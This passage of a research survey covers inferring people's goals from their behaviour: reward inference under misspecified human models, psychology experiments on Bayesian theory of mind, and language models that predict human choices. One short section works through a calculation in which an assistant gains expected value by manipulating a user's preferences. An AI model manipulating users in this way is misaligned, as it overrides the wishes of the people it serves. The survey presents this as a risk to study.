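Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a learner that finds the reward parameters $\theta$ that make a person's behaviour most probable. With a flat prior, these are the parameters at the peak of the posterior. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

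$$D = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{M(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ and $M(a)$ is the probability the model gives it. If a person steps toward the kettle with probability 0.88 and the model predicts 0.80, the divergence is about 0.02.

Hong and colleagues first proved that when actions are continuous, a tiny divergence can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Someone with $\theta$ near 0 prefers small numbers, and someone with $\theta$ near 1 prefers large ones. Suppose someone with $\theta$ near 0 is also drawn to a tiny interval at the top of the range, where the probability density of their choices is a billion times what the model assumes.

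If that interval covers a trillionth of the range, the person chooses from it about once in 1,700 times, and the divergence is about 0.01. But an observer whose only data point is a choice from that interval will infer that $\theta$ is near 1. The theorem lets an adversary place the person's odd behaviour where the data fall. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

They also proved a more encouraging result, which requires strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount $c$. The condition must hold for both the real person and the model. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

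$$\frac{2}{c}\, \bar{D},$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. With $c = 0.5$ and an average divergence of 0.02, the bound is 0.08, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 in $\theta$. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would require a divergence of 0.0025.

The bound depends heavily on $c$. In the kitchen example with $\beta = 1$, suppose $\theta$ is how much more the person values a step toward the kettle than one toward the fridge. If $\theta$ ranges from −2 to 2, then $c$ is about 0.105, and a divergence of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.38. If $\theta$ ranges from −5 to 5, the same divergence gives a bound of 6. The bound is larger because someone with a strong preference steps toward the kettle almost every time, so their behaviour reveals little about how strong the preference is.

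Some simple tasks violate the condition. In a small grid from the paper, going up is the best move only if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing the person go up therefore supports two separate ranges of $\theta$, and a small error in the model could move the best estimate from one to the other.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether realistic biases cause such large errors. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, while avoiding lava. The learner had to infer the goal's value. 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, and the simulated person either underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, small divergences between the learner's model and the person's behavior produced small errors in the inferred reward.

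The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to fly.

To test this with human data, the researchers collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed near-optimal flying with the imitation policy in different proportions. The learner inferred the position more accurately as the imitation policy's share rose.

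This is good evidence that ordinary biases don't have to cause disaster, but the test was easy in some important ways. The learner was estimating a single number whose range it knew, and the human models were improved by mixing in more of the correct model, which someone building a real assistant wouldn't have.

### A more pessimistic analysis

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors a human model can tolerate if the observer knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action in every state. They found that the Boltzmann model tolerates quite a lot of error if the aim is only to find the best policy. The person can make mistakes in almost any pattern, as long as the best actions are always the most likely.

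The Boltzmann model tolerates much less error if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones, because then only $\beta$ can be wrong. In the kitchen example, an observer who assumes $\beta = 0.2$ when it is really 1 would eventually infer that a step toward the kettle is worth 10 more than one toward the fridge, rather than 2 more. The observer would overestimate the difference but still rank the two steps correctly.

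With unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward, and the overconfidence described earlier is a problem of limited data. The scale of the reward still matters when an assistant decides whether to ask a question.

None of the standard models Skalse and Abate studied is robust to a wrong discount rate, the factor by which a person values a reward less for each step of delay. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even the smallest error in this rate can lead to a very different reward, although they had supposed in 2023 that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct reward.

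To see why, suppose someone can either go straight home or first do a chore, which they start at one time step and finish at the next. Take any reward function and make a second one by adding 950 points for starting the chore and subtracting 1,000 for finishing it. With a discount rate of 0.95, the two changes cancel, since 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. Both reward functions therefore predict the same behaviour, so observing the person can't distinguish them. With a discount rate of 0.94, the second reward function makes the chore 10 points more attractive, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

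A wrong model of the environment causes similar problems. Skalse and Abate describe two reward functions that both favour moving right on a slippery floor. On a floor with good grip, one still favours moving right, but the other favours moving left. An observer who is wrong about the floor could infer the opposite of what the person wants.

The disagreement with Hong and colleagues is partly about how to measure the distance between reward functions. They used the squared difference between parameters. By that measure, valuing tea at 0.01 and a snack at 0 is very close to valuing tea at 0 and a snack at 0.01, even though these preferences are opposites. If the snack is worth 0, valuing tea at 1 and valuing it at 100 both rank tea above the snack, but the measure puts them far apart.

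Skalse and Abate used a measure called STARC, which removes the parts of a reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies, rescales the rest to a standard size, and compares the results. A distance of 0 means two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. By this measure, no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee an error below 1 if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts.

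The results also rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of reward parameters fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate study the worst case, in which one bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. They acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards might restore some of the guarantees.

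A Bayesian prior can provide a softer version of that restriction. In the chore example, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate changes the chore's value by 10 points only because the offsetting rewards are so large. If the prior makes rewards above 10 points very improbable, the same error will usually change the value by at most 0.1. So the pessimistic theorems show that a sensible Bayesian model's accuracy can depend heavily on the prior, not that the model will usually fail. But an assistant that has to allow for open-ended goals can't safely exclude many rewards in advance.

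### Common ways to misread people

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) deals with observers who are wrong about which options a person had. In its main example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices. With the numbers from the kitchen example, it would raise the probability of that taste from 0.5 to 0.88, even though the purchase is no evidence for it.

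Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in gridworlds with lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the correct list of the person's options. When the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus a better one the person didn't have, the average loss was 0.23. When the list contained a better option but left out some of the person's real ones, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7.

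The worst losses occur when the person picks the best of several bad options and that option is the worst one on the robot's list. In one simulation, the person could only take long routes through lava and chose the one with slightly less of it. The robot had listed shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that the person liked both lava and long walks. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of listing too many options. An assistant could similarly conclude that someone likes editing a spreadsheet by hand when they don't know that a formula would do the job.

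False beliefs can be just as misleading. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know everything relevant might conclude that this person wanted a walk. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting passwords, and a model could infer that this person enjoys resetting them. Probabilistic programs like those of Evans and colleagues can allow for such mistakes, but only if someone thought to include them.

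People can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose Alice now has a paper to write, and can do a day of work that costs her 1 and brings a reward of 2.4 the next day. She discounts for delay, as in the doughnut example, here dividing costs and rewards by 1 plus the number of days until they occur. Working today is worth −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 to her, but planning to work tomorrow is worth −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. So she puts it off every day until the deadline, when she can no longer wait and does the work.

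Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on a similar case with a nine-day deadline. After six days of delay, a model that allowed only random mistakes gave a very high probability that Alice didn't care about the task. A model that also allowed for this kind of discounting never gave that a high probability. When Alice did the work on the last day, the simpler model treated her behaviour as mostly noise, and its estimate returned to roughly its original value.

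Long tasks make such errors harder to notice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details might predict less accurately. The record of someone's behavior can also be incomplete, for example if it includes a student's daily reading online but not the exam or job that the reading was for.

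People may also behave differently when they are trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that must infer whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just trying to get somewhere walks on it half the time, while a person who is teaching always does. Starting from even odds, a robot that sees the person take the pavement assigns a two-thirds probability to grass being forbidden if it assumes ordinary behaviour, and a probability of one if it assumes teaching.

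Milli and Dragan proved that a robot never does better by wrongly assuming that a person is teaching than by wrongly assuming that they aren't. This holds in any game where the human and the robot have the same payoff, provided that the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes and that teaching improves on ordinary behaviour.

They then tested the robots on data from 60 people who moved through gridworlds, some of whom had been told that a learner would see what they did. The robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the other robot even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

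One reason is that only 70% of those people fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the robot that expected teaching still got 90% of its inferences right and outperformed the other robot. Real people must therefore have departed from the teaching model in other ways too, which is a serious concern for Lazarski and Fisac's signalling method.

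A human model that predicts behaviour better might not infer goals better. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observations in which one model makes the observed actions four times as probable as another does, but gives the true goals a lower probability (0.125 instead of 0.148). This happens partly because both models assume that two goals are equally common, when one accounts for six of the nine cases. The second model's error about behaviour happens to cancel out this error in the prior. With the correct prior, the first model would also reach 0.148. Developers who tune a human model to predict clicks or messages should therefore check separately whether it infers the right goals.

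Finally, the true goal may be missing from the list, as the open window was in the kitchen example. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that a robot should estimate how well each of its goals explains what the person does, and learn less from that behaviour if none explains it well.

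Suppose someone looking for their phone takes five steps toward the kettle and five toward the fridge. Under either listed goal, these steps are about 77 times more probable if $\beta = 0$ than if $\beta = 1$. An observer that considers both values will infer that the person's steps have little to do with tea or snacks. This method would still fail to detect that someone was walking to the window above the kettle, because wanting tea would explain their steps just as well.

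### Learning people's biases from data

A developer could try to learn the planner from data instead of describing each bias by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, using simulated people with systematic biases.

They needed extra assumptions to avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann had identified. One approach trained the network on tasks where the reward was known, and the other started with a planner that was close to rational and let it adapt. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version of this work a promising first try.

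Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Hong and colleagues summarise the result as showing that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge. Better networks may have reduced the loss since 2019, but they wouldn't remove the need for an assumption that separates biases from goals.

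Knowing which bias a person has can be very useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which wrong human models caused large reward errors that shrank as the models improved. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knows how a person is irrational can sometimes learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. One reason is that a perfectly rational person who prefers tea always picks it, whether the preference is slight or strong. A person with $\beta = 1$ picks it 52% of the time if they prefer it by 0.1 and 88% of the time if they prefer it by 2, so an observer can infer how strong the preference is from how often they make mistakes.

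### If people don't have a fixed reward function

All of this research assumes that a true reward function exists. Tan argues for explicit models of users' goals but has also challenged this assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be measured on a single scale. Someone choosing between a career and caring for a parent may not have a number for each, even a hidden one. A model that forces both onto one scale would then return a precise posterior over a reward function the person doesn't have.

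Preferences can also change, and the assistant can cause the change. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could give an assistant a reason to manipulate people. Suppose serving Alice's current wishes is worth 5. The assistant could instead make her want something easier to provide, which would be worth 10 by her new wishes and 4.98 by her old ones. If the assistant assigns just a 1% probability to her new wishes being the ones that count, manipulation has an expected value of 5.03, slightly more than the 5 from leaving her alone.

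Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. An assistant could still use Bayes' rule to infer what someone is trying to do in a particular task, but its developers would no longer treat the inferred goal as a complete account of what the person values. Those standards could forbid the assistant from changing Alice's wishes even when its calculation favoured doing so.

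## Experiments comparing Bayesian models with people's judgements

People infer each other's goals all the time, so they must rely on the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour alone can't supply. Psychologists have tried to identify these assumptions by showing people short scenes, asking what the characters want or believe, and checking which model's answers are closest to theirs. If Bayesian theory of mind is right, the best match should be a model that infers desires and beliefs from actions by assuming that people plan approximately rationally.

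These experiments usually measure fit by the correlation $r$ between the model's outputs and people's average ratings. It equals 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

### Figures in mazes

In the first experiment of Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched a small circle move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The letters A, B and C marked three possible goals, and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. The instructions described the circle as an intelligent alien heading for a goal. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

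Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the fixed-goal, changing-goal and subgoal models that Blokpoel and colleagues later proved tractable. They also tested a simple heuristic in which the inferred goal is whatever the figure moved toward in its last step.

The gap in the wall helped to distinguish the models. Sometimes the figure walked around the wall, although the gap would have been a shorter way to B, and its next steps fit A and B equally well. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because a figure heading for B would have used the gap. The Bayesian models also favoured A, while the heuristic rated A and B about equally. If the figure then turned toward B, people and the changing-goal model switched to B, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

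In the second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same figure and predicted its route from a new starting place. If every journey had made a detour through the same square, people expected the next one to do so too. The correlations were:

| Assumed goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
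|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the figure last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic's correlation of 0.96 shows how easy it is to read too much into a high correlation. In most scenes of the first experiment, all four models gave similar answers, and a few scenes produced most of the difference between them.

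No single model matched people's judgements best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues calculated how well each type of goal explained all the paths in an experiment, and the type that explained them best also best matched people's judgements. They suggest that people choose which type of goal to attribute to others based on the behaviour they see. An assistant would have to choose among many more types.

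The first two experiments also cast doubt on what $\beta$ measures. They used the same paths, so the figures were equally rational in both. But the best-fitting $\beta$ for the changing-goal model fell from 2.0 to 0.5 when the question changed from the current goal to an earlier one. By the formula from the kitchen example, an observer with a $\beta$ of 0.5 needs four steps to learn what an observer with a $\beta$ of 2.0 learns from one. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task was harder, or that its instructions led people to expect the figures to move more erratically. Either way, the fitted $\beta$ partly describes the observers, so an engineer who used it in an assistant to represent how rational users are would be using the wrong quantity.

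### Wanting and believing

The maze models assume that the figure knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In its main example, a hungry student leaves the office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. A building hides a second parking spot, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and expected to find it in the hidden spot, although no Mexican truck appears.

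A simplified calculation shows how one walk can reveal both a desire and a false belief. Suppose the student's favourite could be any of the three trucks and they could expect any of the three possibilities in the hidden spot, with all nine combinations equally likely. The student looks around the corner with probability 0.9 if they expect their favourite there, and 0.1 otherwise. On finding the Lebanese truck, they turn back with probability 0.9 if they like Korean food best, 0.1 if they like Lebanese food best, and 0.5 if they like Mexican food best, since their second choice could be Korean or Lebanese.

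Multiplying these probabilities and dividing by the total raises the combination "wants Mexican and expects Mexican" from 0.11 to 0.48. No other combination gets more than 0.10. An observer who assumed that the student already knew about the Lebanese truck would have to treat the trip as a mistake.

The full model represents the student's planning as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the student updates beliefs from what is in view and receives a small penalty for each step. Baker and colleagues compared it with a version in which the student already knows where the trucks are, a version with no penalty for walking, and a model that predicts ratings directly from the student's movements without modelling any planning.

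| Model | What the student wants | What the student believed | Where the hidden carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first two columns come from 16 people who rated 73 scenes. The last comes from a second experiment, in which 176 people knew someone's order of preference among three food carts, saw the path the person took, and had to work out where the carts were. The same skill could help an assistant, because a user's actions are often evidence about things that the user can see and the assistant can't.

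The full model is clearly the best overall, since it is the only one that does well in all three columns. But movement cues, with weights fitted to people's ratings, predicted beliefs about as well. The 73 scenes also fell into only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions of what the student wanted had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.07). They point out that people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type, as the model had predicted, but the scenes still provided closer to seven tests of the desire predictions than 73.

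They originally made 78 scenes but left five out of the analysis because the behaviour in them didn't fit a rational agent. That makes sense in a test of how people interpret rational behaviour, but it would be a serious omission in a test of an assistant, whose users will often behave in ways that don't fit.

### One planner inside another

Some goals are about other people's goals. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, showed 20 adults a maze containing a flower, a tree, a small figure and a large one. The small figure wanted to reach the flower or the tree. The large figure could want either of these too, or it could want to help or hinder the small one, for example by pushing it or moving a boulder. For a helper or hinderer, the model sets

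$$R_{\text{large}} = \rho\, E[R_{\text{small}}] - \text{cost of the large figure's action},$$

where $E[R_{\text{small}}]$ is the reward the large figure expects the small one to get. A positive $\rho$ makes it a helper and a negative $\rho$ makes it a hinderer.

The model must first compute how the small figure would plan, then use that result to predict what a large figure that wants to help would do. The observer inverts this calculation to infer the figures' goals from their actions. Ullman and colleagues modelled only this level of reasoning, so the small figure doesn't reason about the large one's intentions. The helper is like the assistant in an assistance game, except that it already knows what the other player wants.

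Over 96 clips, the model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.83, against 0.77 for a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. The cue model did slightly better for the flower and the tree, but much worse for helping (0.67 against 0.86) and hindering (0.66 against 0.81), because pushing someone can help or hinder them. It also generalised badly. Its correlation fell to 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenes without a boulder and tested it on scenes with one. This is probably the best argument in these experiments for modelling goals explicitly, since an assistant will constantly meet situations that its designers didn't anticipate.

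The model's judgements sometimes differed from the participants' early in a scene. In one scene, the large figure pushes the small one a single step toward the flower and then leaves for the tree. Participants saw the push as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, because the small figure was already almost at the flower and a sensible helper would not have bothered to push. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with a goal they think is unlikely to succeed, though the formula gives them little reason to.

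### What "might" means

Later researchers have studied what people infer from evidence other than seeing someone walk. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger modelled how people infer mental states from traces, such as a door that someone left open in a hurry. In *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernández (2021) found that people draw graded conclusions about a speaker's mind from the simple phrases the speaker uses to refer to things.

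The study most relevant to AI assistants is *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024). Participants watched a player in a maze try to reach one of four gems. The player might need keys, which were hidden in two or three boxes. One group wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, such as "The player believes box 1 may contain a blue key or a red key." Two other groups, of about a hundred people each, rated how likely such sentences were to be true as the scene unfolded.

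The model, called LaBToM, has two parts. The first is a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which translates each sentence into a formal language where words about belief stand for probability thresholds. "Might" means that the player assigns the claim a probability of at least 0.20. The threshold is 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". A player who puts the probability that box 1 holds a blue key at 0.3 therefore thinks it might hold one but doesn't believe it does. The second part is a Bayesian model like the one for the food trucks, which infers the player's goal and beliefs from their movements. LaBToM then calculates how strongly the movements support the sentence, giving 0.5 if they provide no evidence for or against it.

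The language model's translations were equivalent to the researchers' own for 91% of sentences, but for only 42% when it had to translate directly into statements about probabilities, without words like "might". The two formal languages could express the same things, but the first was much easier to translate into. Anyone who wants to connect language to an explicit model of intent should therefore consider how easy a formal language is to translate into, as well as what it can express.

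LaBToM's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's. The correlation was 0.40 for a version whose player moves toward the gem without planning to fetch keys, and 0.10 for a version whose player already knows where the keys are. That last version is equivalent to the full model in an earlier paper by the same group, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), which reported that the model fit people's judgements much better than its rivals did. A model that does well on one set of scenes can therefore fail almost completely on a slightly wider one.

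GPT-4o scored 0.52, the highest of the language models without a Bayesian component. It received a picture, a written account of the player's movements, and people's ratings of the four other sentences about the same scene. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.23. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to sentences that people found unlikely, which suggests that it made poor use of evidence against a belief.

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because LaBToM received an exact symbolic description of each maze and the researchers fitted its thresholds and $\beta$ to the human ratings. These advantages don't seem to explain the gap. GPT-4o did worse with symbolic descriptions than with pictures, and LaBToM still scored 0.71 with the worst-fitting thresholds within a limited range.

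More seriously, both language models date from 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models now match people on static tests of reasoning about minds, but that the link between how they represent beliefs and how they plan actions is still brittle. LaBToM's lead over GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that an explicit model would beat a current assistant.

LaBToM's judgements also differ from people's in ways that matter for an assistant. It treats knowledge as true belief, whereas people seem to require a good reason for the belief, such as having seen inside the box. For sentences about what the player knew at the start, its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.31, even with the researchers' own translations. GPT-4o reached 0.51 on these sentences without example ratings.

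LaBToM's probabilities are also more extreme than people's, and a correlation may not show this. Suppose people give three goals probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and a model gives them 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The correlation is 0.95, but with the payoffs from the kitchen example, an assistant using the model's probabilities would act at once, while one using people's probabilities would ask first.

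The method is also hard to scale. In the largest puzzles, nine possible arrangements of keys, 165 possible beliefs about them and four goals made 5,940 combinations, and the model took up to 20 seconds for each of the player's actions. With 100 arrangements, it would have to consider about 69 million combinations, which could take more than two and a half days per action at the same speed per combination. Ying and colleagues expect larger problems to need approximate methods such as sequential Monte Carlo.

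The experiments also suggest that people may cope by considering only the beliefs that matter for what someone is doing. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) gives this some support. When people ranked statements by how likely they would be to attribute each belief to someone, the best single predictor of their rankings was causal relevance, meaning how much the belief helped cause the person's actions.

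### Agreeing with observers and being right

These correlations compare a model's judgements with those of people watching a character. They don't show whether either would be right about a real person's goals. An onlooker and a model could agree that the shopper in the peanut example likes flashy packaging, and both would be wrong.

Baker and colleagues recognised this problem in 2017. They wrote that people may plan well when walking to get food, in which case observers who expect efficient behaviour will usually be right. But observers may expect too much rationality in areas where people plan badly. A Bayesian model could then describe observers correctly but describe the people they observe poorly. Finding out how often this happens requires data on what people really choose.

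The experimenters also supplied most of the structure. Participants usually chose among three or four goals that they could see on the screen or read in the instructions. The subgoal model in the mazes was a partial exception, because in the third experiment any square could be a goal or subgoal. That allowed thousands of combinations, but only of locations. None of these experiments tested whether a model could come up with a goal such as "make this report less embarrassing for my manager". In 2009 Baker and colleagues said it wasn't clear whether their findings would generalise beyond the laboratory.

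A defender of these models can reply that agreement with observers is itself valuable. People usually word requests for a human listener and expect an assistant to understand them as another person would. If someone says that a colleague "might" know about a meeting, the assistant should take "might" to mean what most listeners take it to mean, even if another threshold would be more convenient. Users may also find human-like misunderstandings easier to anticipate and correct. The 2017 paper mentions machines that interact with people in "more fluent, human-like ways" as a possible use of its model.

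This is a good argument for requests and other behaviour meant to be understood, but it is much weaker for behaviour that isn't aimed at anyone, such as repeatedly forgetting a password, because the person hasn't tried to make their goal clear. Even for requests, people don't always communicate as a theory predicts, as Milli and Dragan found with people who were trying to teach.

Sometimes an assistant should also understand more than an ordinary observer would. In one of the key puzzles, the player's route implied that they had first expected to find a red key in box 1, so they couldn't have thought box 2 was the most likely place for it. LaBToM drew this conclusion, but the participants mostly didn't. This lowered the model's correlation with people's judgements, even though its inference followed from the evidence and the assumptions about how the player plans. To distinguish such cases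 from real errors, an experiment would have to give people private goals, record what they do, and score both the model and the human observers against those goals.

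## Large datasets of human choices: how well can the human model be learned?

Most of the human models described so far began as a formula a researcher wrote, usually Boltzmann rationality with a correction or two. Researchers now have records of millions of human choices, and a neural network can learn from these directly. To replace the formulas in a Bayesian model of intent, a learned model would have to give the probability of each action given each goal a person might have.

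### What language models expect of people

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about people, so the easiest approach is to ask one what someone will do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems in which people choose between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Liu and colleagues asked five language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3) to predict the choices in 9,831 of the problems.

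The researchers compared people's choices and models' predictions with a simple rule: take the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability). People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with what people chose. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what the human participants had done. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions matched the rule less closely but correlated no better with people's choices. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

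Random mistakes alone probably can't explain the gap between people and the rule. If the differences in expected value follow a bell curve, a Boltzmann chooser who cares only about expected value would correlate with the rule at about 0.8 or more for any $\beta$ above zero, ignoring sampling error. People also depart from the rule systematically. For instance, they tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain and to avoid a small chance of a loss.

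Liu and colleagues then tested the models on the observer's problem. The task is to judge how strongly someone's choice among groups of sweets suggests that they like one particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. People had ranked 47 such choices in an earlier study, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a Bayesian model that used the Boltzmann formula. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation with people's of 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 when the choices were among electric shocks.

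GPT-4o interpreted people's choices much as human observers do, and both assumed that people choose more rationally than they do. An engineer who used such a model to supply the likelihoods would probably get overconfident inferences about intent, and comparing them with human observers' inferences wouldn't reveal the error.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, complicate this picture. They asked twelve models classic psychology questions. On questions about preferences, such as whether to gamble to avoid a loss, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, and Claude 2 to only one. On questions about beliefs, larger and newer models answered more rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. However, the models were answering for themselves, not predicting anyone else's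 answers. Six preference questions are also too few to establish much, and the newest models tested belong to the same generation as GPT-4o.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on newer models in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, and compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions or reason. The further training made models worse at predicting human responses in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning. But for instruction-following models, the effect grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

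These were open-weight models, so the size of the effect in frontier assistants is unknown. If the effect holds there too, developers might predict what people will do better by keeping the base model as a separate human model than by asking the finished assistant. Binz and colleagues also gave the models personal details such as a participant's age, nationality and education, but this hardly changed how accurately the models predicted individuals. A user's profile may therefore be a poor substitute for evidence of what that user does.

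### Training on ten million choices

A developer can also train a language model on the choices themselves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues did this with Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the participant's responses. They left the original network unchanged and trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original total. They named the result Centaur.

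The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gave probability $p$ to what the person did, averaged over all responses. Lower is better. For participants whose data Centaur had not seen, it scored 0.44, against 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for each task. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64 and 0.57 for the person's actual choice. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model to compare with. It also did well on experiments that were missing from its training data:

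| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such models to each individual and then predict that person's later choices. Binz and colleagues instead measured how well each model predicts the choices of people it wasn't fitted to. That is still a useful test for an assistant, which starts out knowing little about a new user.

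*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Using a smaller network would make Bayesian inference more tractable, because a Bayesian observer would have to run the network separately for each goal it considers.

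Larger models were again clearly better on 18 experiments outside the training data. Only three of the fourteen models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model with no training on human choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that more participants of the same kind would add little and the main limit is the range of experiments.

### What the predictions rest on

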